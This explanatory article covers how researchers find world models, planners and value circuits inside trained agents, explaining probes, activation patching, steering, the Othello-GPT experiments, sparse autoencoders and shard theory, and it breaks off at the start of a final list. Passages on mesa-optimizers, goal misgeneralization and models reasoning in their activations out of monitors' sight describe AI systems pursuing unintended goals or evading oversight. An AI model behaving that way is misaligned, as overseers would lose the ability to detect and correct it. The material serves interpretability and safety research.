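# Finding world models, planners and value circuits inside trained agents

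## What world models, planners and value circuits are

World models, planners and value circuits are internal parts that an AI agent may develop during training. A world model holds information about the agent's surroundings and how actions change them. A planner evaluates possible courses of action and selects one based on its predicted results. A value circuit makes the agent favour certain outcomes, such as reaching the cheese in a maze. Some researchers expect a capable agent to develop all three, with several value circuits, each active in different situations, steering a planner. Training may instead produce only a large, loosely organised collection of learned reactions that happen to work. Watching an agent do its usual task is often not enough to tell these possibilities apart, so researchers examine the network's internals.

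### Rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action. Its environment then changes and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the step was. The agent's policy maps its observations to action probabilities, written π(a|s) for action a in state s. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's total reward. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists a policy, a value function and a model as common components of an agent. Only the policy is required, because it alone determines what the agent does.

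A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state, or from an action taken in a state. In the notation of *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lightly simplified, the value of state s at step h, for an agent that follows policy π until a final step H, is

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t \,\middle|\, s_h = s\right]$$

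where r_t is the reward at step t and 𝔼 averages over whatever chance plays a part. The action value, Q, fixes the first action to a and follows π from then on:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_h + V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s_{h+1}) \,\middle|\, s_h = s,\ a_h = a\right]$$

Many authors also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes.

Take a grid of one row and four squares: A, B, C and D. The agent starts on B. Square A holds a crumb worth 4, square D holds a piece of cheese worth 10, every move costs 1, and eating either food ends the episode. With no discounting, and a policy that goes on from C to the cheese, the two possible first moves compare like this:

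| Move from B | Next square | Reward now | Value of next square | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 (episode over) | 3 |
| Right | C | −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 |

Moving left has the higher immediate reward (3 versus −1), but moving right has the higher action value (8 versus 3). These values depend on the agent's policy. If the agent always moves left, the value of C is only 2, because the agent will walk back past B to the crumb.

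### What each part would do

In the corridor, a world model would contain the fact that the cheese is on D and the fact that moving right from B leads to C. The second fact belongs to the transition model, the part of a world model that specifies which state follows from a given state and action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" only for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with bounded error, and notes that others use the term for a representation of the current state alone. These definitions differ because a network could hold a perfect map of the corridor without any information about what "right" does.

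Value circuits would rate the outcomes. Suppose one circuit adds 10 to any outcome that includes cheese, another adds 4 for a crumb, and a third subtracts 1 for every move. Together these match the corridor's rewards, but value circuits don't have to match the rewards. Unlike a value function, which estimates future reward and can be accurate or inaccurate, a value circuit only has to make the agent favour something. It may do so only in some contexts. For instance, the crumb circuit might activate only when a crumb is on the next square.

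The planner would use these to choose a move. It forms the sequences "left" and "right, right", and the transition model predicts that they end at the crumb and the cheese. The circuits rate them 4 − 1 = 3 and 10 − 2 = 8, so the agent moves right. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets similar conditions for calling an agent a planner. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An agent that only stores the numbers 3 and 8 and picks the larger doesn't meet these conditions, however well it plays, because it never forms a sequence of future actions.

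The same parts can produce different behaviour depending on how they connect. Coupling is the way one part's output reaches another part and changes what it does. The crumb circuit might act on the planner's ratings, or bypass the planner and push directly towards "left" whenever a crumb is near. Suppose a pane of glass now separates B from A, and the cheese is gone. If the circuit works through the planner, and the transition model covers glass, the agent doesn't try to reach the crumb, because no plan reaches it. If the circuit pushes on the action directly, the agent bumps against the glass.

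### The same behaviour from a table

An agent can walk to the cheese without any of this machinery. A table with two entries, "on B, go right" and "on C, go right", produces the same moves as the planner. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that storing functions as lookup tables is a standard technique when there are few states and actions.

The planner and the two-entry table choose differently when the food changes places. If the cheese is now on A and the crumb on D, a planner with an up-to-date world model rates "left" at 9 and "right, right" at 2, so it goes left. The table still sends the agent right.

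That test is weaker than it seems. A table with four entries would cover both layouts. Tables become impractical for larger problems such as Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. An eight-by-eight board allows about 24 trillion arrangements of the player, four boxes and four targets, even before adding walls. But an agent can handle new layouts without planning. The rule "move towards the cheese" works in every layout of the corridor, including ones the agent has never met, without considering any sequences of actions. Bush and colleagues note that the planning-like play of the agent they studied could in principle have come from other mechanisms. Success on new inputs therefore rules out pure memorisation but not clever rules of thumb.

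### Built-in parts and learned parts

In some agents, the world model and planner are easy to find because the designers built them in. MuZero, a game-playing program, runs a search algorithm over a model of its environment, and both are identifiable in its code. Other agents are trained model-free, which means the designers supply no explicit world model or search procedure. The agent gets observations and rewards, and training strengthens whatever internal computation leads to more reward. "Model-free" describes only this setup, so the trained agent may still contain a world model or a planner, which training must then have produced.

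Such a part is hard to find because it has no label. A neural network is made of units that do simple arithmetic. A unit with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1 computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The result, 5, is an activation, which changes with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images and game boards, applies the same small grid of weights at every position, so its activations form grids laid out like the board, called channels. In the Sokoban agent of Bush and colleagues, each of the three main layers keeps 2,048 numbers in its memory, as 32 channels of eight by eight squares. A world model in that agent would have to be some pattern among these numbers and the weights that act on them.

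### Beliefs and motives

Suppose a researcher finds an activation in the corridor agent, changes it, and the agent now walks left from B instead of right. Two quite different things could have happened. The edit may have altered the agent's information about where the cheese is, so that the agent heads for A as a place with cheese. Or it may have altered what the agent favours, so that the agent heads for A as the place with the crumb. The first is a change of belief and the second a change of motive. (The words describe roles in producing behaviour and imply nothing about experience.)

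The first move is the same in both cases, but we can distinguish them by swapping the foods, so that the cheese is on A and the crumb is on D, while keeping the edit in place. The agent with the edited belief still believes the cheese is on A, which is now correct, so it goes left. The agent with the edited value circuits rates crumbs at 10 and cheese at 4, so it gives "right, right" a score of 8 and "left" a score of 3, and goes right.

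These parts are harder to tell apart in real networks. If an agent always heads for the cheese in training, the cheese's location and the agent's destination are the same square in every training episode. An activation that tracks that square could belong to the world model, to a value circuit, or to both.

### Learned search and learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for something training might produce: a network that itself searches for outputs, such as actions or plans, that score well on an objective it has learned. The training algorithm is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well on the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally expected total reward. The network's learned objective is called the mesa-objective. Nobody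 writes it down; it is whatever objective training found that led to good enough performance.

Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The two-entry table isn't a mesa-optimizer either, although it earns the same 8 points as the planner. Nor is an agent whose value circuits influence its actions directly, without search, even though it has motives in the sense above. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Value circuits that switch on and off with context cast doubt on that assumption, since the same planner could pursue different goals at different times.

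A learned objective might differ from the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated this with an imagined agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach doors" and "reach red things" earn the same reward in training, so the agent could learn either. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to the doors or to the red objects.

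Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) later ran similar experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the route to the gem ran through the line. In CoinRun, a platform game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. In another maze experiment, an agent controlling a mouse ran to the corner where the cheese had always been during training.

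In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new environment keeps its capabilities but acts as though it were pursuing a different reward from the intended one. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that skilfully avoids every pit but runs past the coin has misgeneralized its goal, whereas one that falls into a pit has failed in capability. The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it follows a fixed policy with no goal. The agent has misgeneralized if it earns little reward and, on average, the goal-directed explanation makes its path more probable.

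This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not require a mesa-optimizer or any explicit representation of a goal. It also leaves the goal partly open. The CoinRun agent's play fits both "move right" and "move to the tall wall at the end", and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first. They also found that the agent's critic, which is trained to output a value function, had learned a proxy tied to a location, while the actor, which chooses actions, had learned one tied to a direction. Reading the critic alone would therefore have given a misleading account of what the agent was going to do.

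More varied training helps. For example, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun result. But someone has to know which variation to add, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found the failure in grid worlds where a standard training method randomised the layouts.

### Why the inside matters

An agent's goals may become apparent only in situations that its training never contained, when the agent is already acting on them. Testers cannot try every situation in advance, and making the agent more competent does not solve the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better transition model should make an agent less clumsy in new surroundings, but that if the agent rates outcomes by a skewed standard, better predictions let it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.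 Researchers might be able to spot the wrong goal beforehand if they could find the parts of the agent that rate outcomes and see how those parts connect to its actions.

Language models have been easier to inspect because they often write out their reasoning before they act. But they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation that tests leading models before release. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, according to an account of the findings on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). No model tested earlier had got beyond problems of about six minutes. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends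 in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes the increase in unwritten reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture. Developers want better pretraining for other reasons, so the trend is unlikely to reverse by itself. Any reasoning that a model doesn't write down exists only in its activations.

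## How researchers locate, read and change internal parts

A researcher who suspects that certain activations in the corridor agent hold the cheese's location could mean three things, each stronger than the last. The first is that the activations contain the information. The second is that the agent also uses it, so changing the information would change the agent's behaviour. The third is that the agent uses it in the role claimed, here as a belief about where the cheese is rather than, say, a preference for one end of the corridor.

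These claims need different evidence, because a network can hold information that it doesn't act on. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). Reading the activations can show that the information is present. Showing that the network uses it generally takes an experiment that changes the activations. Showing what role it plays takes a change for which the rival explanations predict different behaviour, as when we swapped the cheese and the crumb.

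### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity from activations. To build one, a researcher runs the agent on many inputs, records the activations h each time, and labels each record with the right answer, such as "cheese on D". A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{logit} = w \cdot h + b$$

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until positive logits go with "yes" and negative ones with "no". With several possible answers, each gets its own weights, and the probe picks the answer with the highest logit. The researcher then tests the probe on new inputs.

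Researchers keep probes simple so that they don't credit the agent with computation done by the probe. A large network that receives a picture of a maze could learn to solve the maze itself, so its success wouldn't be evidence about the agent. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If it succeeds, a later unit in the agent's network could read the same information directly, as *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes for neurons in the brain.

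Even a linear probe needs a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the raw Sokoban board instead of the agent's activations. If those had done as well, the activations would have added nothing. A simple rule can also predict some quantities well. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, probed language models for the values of moves on a grid, where the distance to the goal is a good guide to those values, so they checked positions in which an obstacle made the distance misleading.

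A probe can learn the wrong thing. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot policies, describes a probe meant to locate the target object. If the target was a red mug in every training example, the probe may learn only to locate the red mug, and it will look accurate until it is tested with a different target.

A linear probe's failure to find information is also ambiguous, because the model may hold that information in a form the probe cannot read. Fel and colleagues found that some methods for removing a concept from a vision model left information about it in how activations varied together. A probe that could multiply pairs of activations recovered the concept.

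### Swapping and removing activations

Resampling, also known as activation patching, tests which internal parts a behaviour depends on. The researcher runs the corridor agent with the cheese on A and saves its activations, then runs it with the cheese on D and overwrites one channel with the saved version. If the agent now goes left toward A, its choice depends on that channel. Repeating this for each channel helps locate the ones that affect the choice.

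The swap carries over everything in the channel that differed between the runs, which might include the cheese's location, the planned route and the chosen move. Resampling alone therefore shows that the network uses the channel more easily than it shows what the channel does. Choosing pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, and predicting the new behaviour beforehand, helps to identify the channel's role.

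Researchers can also swap one direction in the activations instead of a whole channel. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes distributed alignment search, which learns the direction by looking for swaps that produce the predicted behaviour. Because the search selects swaps that succeed, they are weak evidence until they also work on fresh examples. The search must also limit how flexible the mapping between algorithm and network can be. The paper cites an argument that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear mapping could match any algorithm to a network, so a match would be poor evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

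Ablation removes part of a network's activity to see what stops working. The researcher sets activations to zero or to their average, or subtracts their component along one direction, then runs the rest of the network. In amnesic probing, the researcher removes the information a probe reads and measures how much worse the network does the task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that work on amnesic probing found that a probe's accuracy need not match the importance of what it reads.

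A good ablation removes all of the target information and little else. The network may still use any target information left behind, and removing too much other information may make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Random ablations of the same size provide a comparison.

### Steering, and a two-coordinate example

Steering adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way. A common way to compute the direction, which *ChainSearch* (2026) includes among its methods, is to take the average activations over examples that have some property and subtract the average over examples that lack it. Another is to use a probe's weights. The two directions can differ even for the same property, which affects how to interpret a failed experiment.

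Let v be the value of an action and let n be independent noise that averages zero. Suppose the network has just two activations:

$$h = (v,\; v + n)$$

The best linear probe for v has weights (1, 0), because the first coordinate is exactly v. The policy, however, reads only the second coordinate, and favours the action more as that number rises. With v = 3 and n = 1, two possible edits have these effects:

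| Edit | Activations | Probe's readout | Number the policy reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 3 | 4 |
| Add (1, 0) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Add (1, 1) | (4, 5) | 4 | 5 |

Adding the probe's own direction, (1, 0), raises the readout but doesn't change the policy. Adding (1, 1) changes both, and is also what happens naturally when v rises by one and the noise stays the same. The policy relies on value through the noisier copy, so someone who tried only (1, 0) might wrongly conclude that the policy ignores value.

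Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) identified the general problem in brain imaging, in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a filter, the weights that best extract a signal, from a pattern, the way the signal shows up in the measurements. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of the activations multiplied by the filter. In our example, writing σ² for variance, that gives

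$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_v^2 & \sigma_v^2 \\ \sigma_v^2 & \sigma_v^2 + \sigma_n^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \sigma_v^2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is the natural direction. Subtracting the average activations for low-value actions from those for high-value actions leads to the same place, because the noise averages out.

A filter can also give a strong weight to a sensor that contains no signal. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor records a signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter for recovering the signal subtracts the second sensor from the first, so it gives both equally strong weights. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

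Language models show a related difference. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the least similar pair of weight vectors. These pairs had a typical cosine similarity of 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, where 1 means identical directions. The typical similarity was 0.99 for the patterns and for the differences of averages.

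Patterns don't always steer behaviour, and probe directions sometimes do. If the policy read neither coordinate, (1, 1) would also fail. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) successfully used probe directions to steer three video-generating models. In clips where an object would have rolled left, adding the probe's "rightward" direction reversed the motion more often than asking for rightward motion in the prompt did. As a control, the researchers added the "leftward" direction, which should reverse nothing.

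Researchers can sometimes steer a model without being able to read the relevant information from it, and the reverse also happens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared steering with the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations through the model's own output weights. Across 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the readout failed in 10, and the readout worked but steering failed in 3. The logit lens can miss information that a trained probe would detect, so the 10 cases don't show that the information was absent. In a Sokoban agent, probe directions had lower causal scores than single channels. For language-model agents, Luo and colleagues estimate the natural change from data with a method called Natural Value Transport.

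### The Othello experiments

The best-known case of probing followed by intervention is Othello-GPT, a GPT-2-type language model that learned to predict the next move in the board game Othello from the moves before it. In Othello, a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps, so one move can change many squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model reliably produces legal moves from this limited input. It could do this by exploiting statistical regularities in the move lists or by keeping track of the board.

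In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read the state of each square of an Othello board from a model's activations, and found that the activations encode the board. They then altered the activations so that the probes read a different board, and checked whether the model's predicted moves fitted the new board. The edits affected the predictions, even for boards that no ordinary game could reach. Memorised sequences can't easily explain this result, because the model had no games with those boards to remember. The result also supports the view that the model uses the encoded board to predict moves. If it does, the edits should lead it to predict moves that are legal on the new board, which a general disturbance to the activations would not do.

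Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then showed that linear probes can read the board if the labels mark whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. Adding the directions found by these probes to the model's activations changed its predictions. A probe can therefore perform poorly because it was trained to predict the wrong variable.

Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal features to the board without supervision. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original studies. However, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) reports that editing one layer had an effect but editing several worked better. The model builds its representation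 of the board gradually and uses it along the way, so researchers may be able to read the board from one layer but need to edit several to control it.

The dispute is mainly about how much the Othello work shows. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took it to support the view that language models build world models, and connected this to a qualified form of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the model has a board representation that has been shown to contribute to its predictions, but argues that calling it a world model does not justify wider claims about understanding. This seems right, and the same caution applies to agents. A board representation isn't a transition model, and a network that only has to predict legal moves needs neither a planner nor a preference for winning.

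### Sparse autoencoders

Probing requires a researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder offers candidates instead. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for any one input:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_k d_k$$

Each direction d is a feature. Its strength f depends on the input and is usually zero. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature to guess what it represents, and can ablate it by subtracting its contribution, f times d, from the activations.

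Tiwari and colleagues used such a dictionary, with 16,384 features, to analyse a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer falsely when asked whether factual statements were true. They then ranked the features by how strongly the probe read each one, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked highly in both flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When the researchers repeated the test on five resamples of the data, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%.

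These flips also illustrate the difference between showing that a model uses a feature and identifying the feature's role. When the researchers ablated 16 of the shared features on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and the model became no more accurate. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" whether or not a statement is true, rather than acting as an honesty mechanism.

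The dictionary is an approximation. A feature with an obvious interpretation may have little influence on behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues also cite evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat ordinary probing methods.

### Reading weights

Researchers can sometimes answer the question from the weights alone, without an experiment. In the two-coordinate example, the policy's weights are (0, 1). Because the first weight is zero, the first coordinate has no direct effect on the policy's output for any input. In a convolutional network, a weight might show that activity on one square raises activity on the square to its right at the next step. This connection could be a small part of a transition model or of a planned route.

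A non-zero weight shows only that one part of a network could affect another. Whether it does depends on the activations. Many networks contain units that pass on their total input if it is positive and output zero otherwise, so a connection through such a unit may have no effect for any input the network normally gets. Large networks also combine so many weights that researchers usually need activations to work out where to look.

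### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can switch on one of these silent connections, as happens in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. The network classifies inputs as A or B using four activations and three hidden units, and any positive output means A. The third unit adds the first two activations, subtracts the other two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs zero for every natural input in the example.

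Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two hidden units remain at zero, but the third computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the network answers A. The edit changed the answer through a connection that no natural input uses, even though the result seems to confirm that the direction controls the class. Using a difference of averages helped in the two-coordinate example, but this case shows that editing along a natural direction doesn't always produce natural activations.

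The problem also occurs in language models, where Grant and colleagues measured shifts away from normal activations caused by edits based on average differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. Such shifts can be harmless, for example if later weights cancel them out. But a shift that appears harmless in one context can change the output in another, which is a reason to test edits in many situations. The software library in *reward-lens* (2026) flags edited activations that lie unusually far from the normal range, then checks whether they had a substantial effect. Unnatural combinations are easy to produce in agents. For example, copying "cheese on A" into an agent that still represents cheese on D may make it represent a corridor with two cheeses, which it has never encountered.

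### Duplicate representations

Redundancy makes ablation hard to interpret. If an agent stores the cheese's location twice and can act on either copy, removing one may change nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't use the information. Probing can lead to the opposite mistake if the probe reads a copy that the policy doesn't use, as in the two-coordinate example.

Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied world models that could learn the same variable from single frames or from changes over time. Either source was enough alone, but when both were available, the model relied on the frames, even in a setting where training would have penalized losing the information over time more heavily. Vakalis could not predict from these penalties which source the model would use, and identified it by removing one source at a time from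 the trained network. The practical lesson for a researcher looking for a value circuit is to try removing suspected copies together as well as separately.

### Behaviour spread over many steps

Researchers developed most of these methods for networks that answer a single question, not for agents that act over many steps. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues point out in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* that resampling needs two comparable runs, whereas an agent's history changes after every action. An error may also begin several steps before it becomes visible, so researchers who examine the failed step can miss the cause.

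Researchers studied a web agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model from Alibaba. Over 300 episodes, about a third of the agent's 2,071 actions referred to page elements that weren't on the list it had been given, such as a search box that did not exist. The researchers tried to create matched pairs of runs by deleting the valid action the agent had chosen. The agent then invented an element only 38% of the time, and after one step the two runs had diverged too far to compare.

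The researchers could not trace the error to a few components either. Their best adjustment to groups of components corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. But a probe partly predicted the error before the agent had written anything, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with the weights of a probe from slightly later corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When the researchers presented the same list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, a standard data format, the correction rate fell to 58%, which suggests that the steering direction was partly tied to the layout of the list.

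## Shard theory and value circuits that bid for plans

The methods above work best when a researcher already has an idea of what to look for, and shard theory supplies one. According to the theory, an agent's values are many separate influences on its decisions, each strengthened by past rewards and active only in certain contexts. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, AI alignment researchers, published it in September 2022 as an account of how people acquire values, and they also apply it to artificial agents.

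Pope and Turner call these influences shards. In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Pope described values as "contextually-activated decision influences". A shard is therefore a kind of value circuit, one that the theory says is formed by reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a postdoc, gives friendship as an example. Seeing a friend smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a lasting influence on decisions in similar situations.

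### From a sip of juice to a plan

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, most of the cortex's detailed wiring starts out random. Second, the brain constantly predicts its next inputs and corrects itself when it is wrong. This is called self-supervised learning because the inputs themselves provide the right answers. Third, the brain also does reinforcement learning, driven by simple reward circuits that the genome specifies.

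Suppose one of those circuits produces reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The genome can't directly specify a liking for juice pouches, because the baby has to learn the concept of a pouch, and that concept won't form at a predictable place in the brain. Any attachment to juice has to develop from the cruder sugar reward.

At first the baby has almost no world model. She happens to pick up a pouch and sip from it, the sugar circuit fires, and her brain strengthens the computations that led to the sip. Working out which computations to strengthen is called credit assignment. After enough sips, she has a habit of moving an arm towards a pouch when it is in the middle of her view. The habit doesn't help when the pouch is behind her.

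Meanwhile, the baby's predictive learning builds a world model that eventually represents juice she can't see. One day she turns around, sees the pouch, and grabs it out of habit. The reward strengthens the grab, and it also strengthens turning around when her world model places juice behind her. Part of her juice-seeking now depends on where she believes the juice is instead of on what she can see.

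Crude planning can develop in the same way. The baby has already learned to predict what her movements do, so she can easily learn the rule "if this movement would bring a pouch into view, make it". That rule leads to juice, so reward strengthens it too. The juice shard is the collection of all such rules, from the first reflex to the ones that use the world model. Pope and Turner call the individual rules subshards.

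In this account, reward shapes the shard without becoming what the shard favours. Pope calls reward the chisel that shapes values. The computations that led to the sip represented juice but not the sugar circuit, so the baby didn't learn to seek activation of that circuit. If she later learned that a wire in her brain could trigger the circuit directly, the juice shard would bid against using it, because her world model would predict less juice-drinking afterwards.

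The argument depends on the baby learning to pursue juice long before she has any concept of a reward circuit. An agent that already represented its reward signal during training might learn to pursue the signal itself.

### How shards bid

A baby also has other shards, such as one for the company of adults, and these may push the planner toward incompatible plans. Pope and Turner describe the way the planner reconciles them as bidding. An active shard raises the chance of plans that the world model predicts will lead to a particular outcome, such as juice, and may lower the chance of plans that don't. Bidding is a metaphor for this influence, which the juice shard has because similar effects on the planner led to juice in the past.

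The theory doesn't specify how the bids combine. The simplest rule is addition. Let a be how active shard i is in a context, and let b be how much it favours the outcome that the world model predicts for a plan:

$$\text{score}(\text{plan}, \text{context}) = \sum_i a_i(\text{context}) \times b_i(\text{predicted outcome})$$

Suppose the baby can crawl to the juice or to an adult. Each shard gives 4 to a plan that reaches its object and −2 to a plan that doesn't. The company shard's activation is always 0.5. The juice shard's activation is 1 when the pouch is in view and 0.25 when the baby knows it is behind her. In the last column, each plan's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, a common way to turn scores into probabilities.

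| Context | Score of juice plan | Score of adult plan | Chance of juice plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pouch in view | 4 − 1 = 3 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 95% |
| Pouch behind her | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.5 + 2 = 1.5 | 18% |

The baby knows where the juice is in both contexts, and her world model predicts the same two outcomes. Her choice changes only because the juice shard is less active in the second context. An agent with one fixed rating for each outcome would rank the plans the same way both times.

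If the baby has learned that the pouch in view is empty, she expects neither juice nor company from crawling to it. The score of that plan falls to −2 − 1 = −3, and she goes to the adult instead. She would still go after the empty pouch if a reflex connected the sight of a pouch directly to her arm. This is the same difference in coupling as in the corridor with the pane of glass.

The example also shows why bidding alone could make an agent dither between plans. The baby sets off for the juice, glances away and loses sight of the pouch. The adult plan now scores higher, so she turns towards the adult until she sees the pouch again. If this continues, she reaches neither. Pope and Turner expect learning to remove most of this dithering, because switching delays or loses reward. In the corridor, for instance, an agent that steps right and back once before reaching the cheese earns 6 points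 instead of 8. Learning will therefore tend to strengthen whatever keeps an agent to a plan it has started.

That pressure doesn't remove every conflict. Pope discusses people who hide Oreos from themselves. This makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a shard that is otherwise inactive. Shards that are active during calm planning can then lead the person to avoid situations where the Oreo shard would control their behaviour. Someone with fixed values for Oreos and fitness would have no reason to hide them, since seeing one wouldn't change which option was better.

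### Why values need not withstand every plan

Turner thinks it is wrong to describe the planner as searching for the plan with the highest combined bids, and dangerous to design an AI system that way. Any learned rating contains errors, and a search for the highest rating tends to find plans whose ratings are too high. This is known as the optimizer's curse. If all plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the top-rated of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the top-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2.

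Some plans could exploit the agent's evaluation in a much worse way than by benefiting from random error. For example, a plan might include building a machine that persuades the agent the plan is excellent. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a positive-sentiment classifier trained on only 200 examples, where the text with the highest score would probably be nonsense. Pope added that people don't want to maximise their internal scores. Few would choose brain surgery that left them falsely convinced that everything was going well.

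Turner proposes that values steer the search instead of serving as its target. Shards use the world model and the planner to bring about outcomes, and they also influence what the agent thinks about next. For example, an agent that values diamonds and can predict the results of its own thinking could look for better ways to make diamonds or for plans that would fool its own judgement. It predicts that the second option would lead to fewer diamonds, so it chooses the first. Turner concludes that the agent's values needn't be robust to every adversarial plan, because the agent has no motive to look for such plans and some motive to avoid them.

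Turner compares two children. One wants to do whatever their mother would rate as working hard, so her ratings must withstand every trick the child can think of. The other wants to work hard, and so has no reason to look for tricks. Values like the second child's can also be imprecise. If someone's liking for sweets consists of thousands of small rules, deleting one, such as "if hungry and someone mentions sweets, salivate", doesn't stop the person from liking sweets.

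The contrast is less sharp than it first appears. Turner's sketch of a program for such an agent starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes, accepts a change if the diamond shard rates the predicted result higher, and repeats. This is still a search guided by a score, but it differs from full maximisation in how many plans it considers, where they come from, and whether the agent can anticipate when its ratings will mislead it. Critics have also pointed out that a rating system made of a billion small patterns would survive the loss of a few, so this kind of tolerance isn't unique to shards.

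Another worry is that a more capable agent considers more plans, which brings the curse back. Turner replies that an agent that already cares about diamonds would foresee the danger and avoid it, for the same reason a person would. This is reasonable, but it requires the agent to be good at predicting its own mistakes and to have the right values before it becomes powerful. Turner accepts that a superintelligent agent with the wrong values would be catastrophic. Context-dependence also creates a risk, since a value learned in one situation may fail to activate in another where people were relying on it.

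### What the theory predicts inside a network

For an artificial agent, shard theory leads to several expectations that researchers can check:

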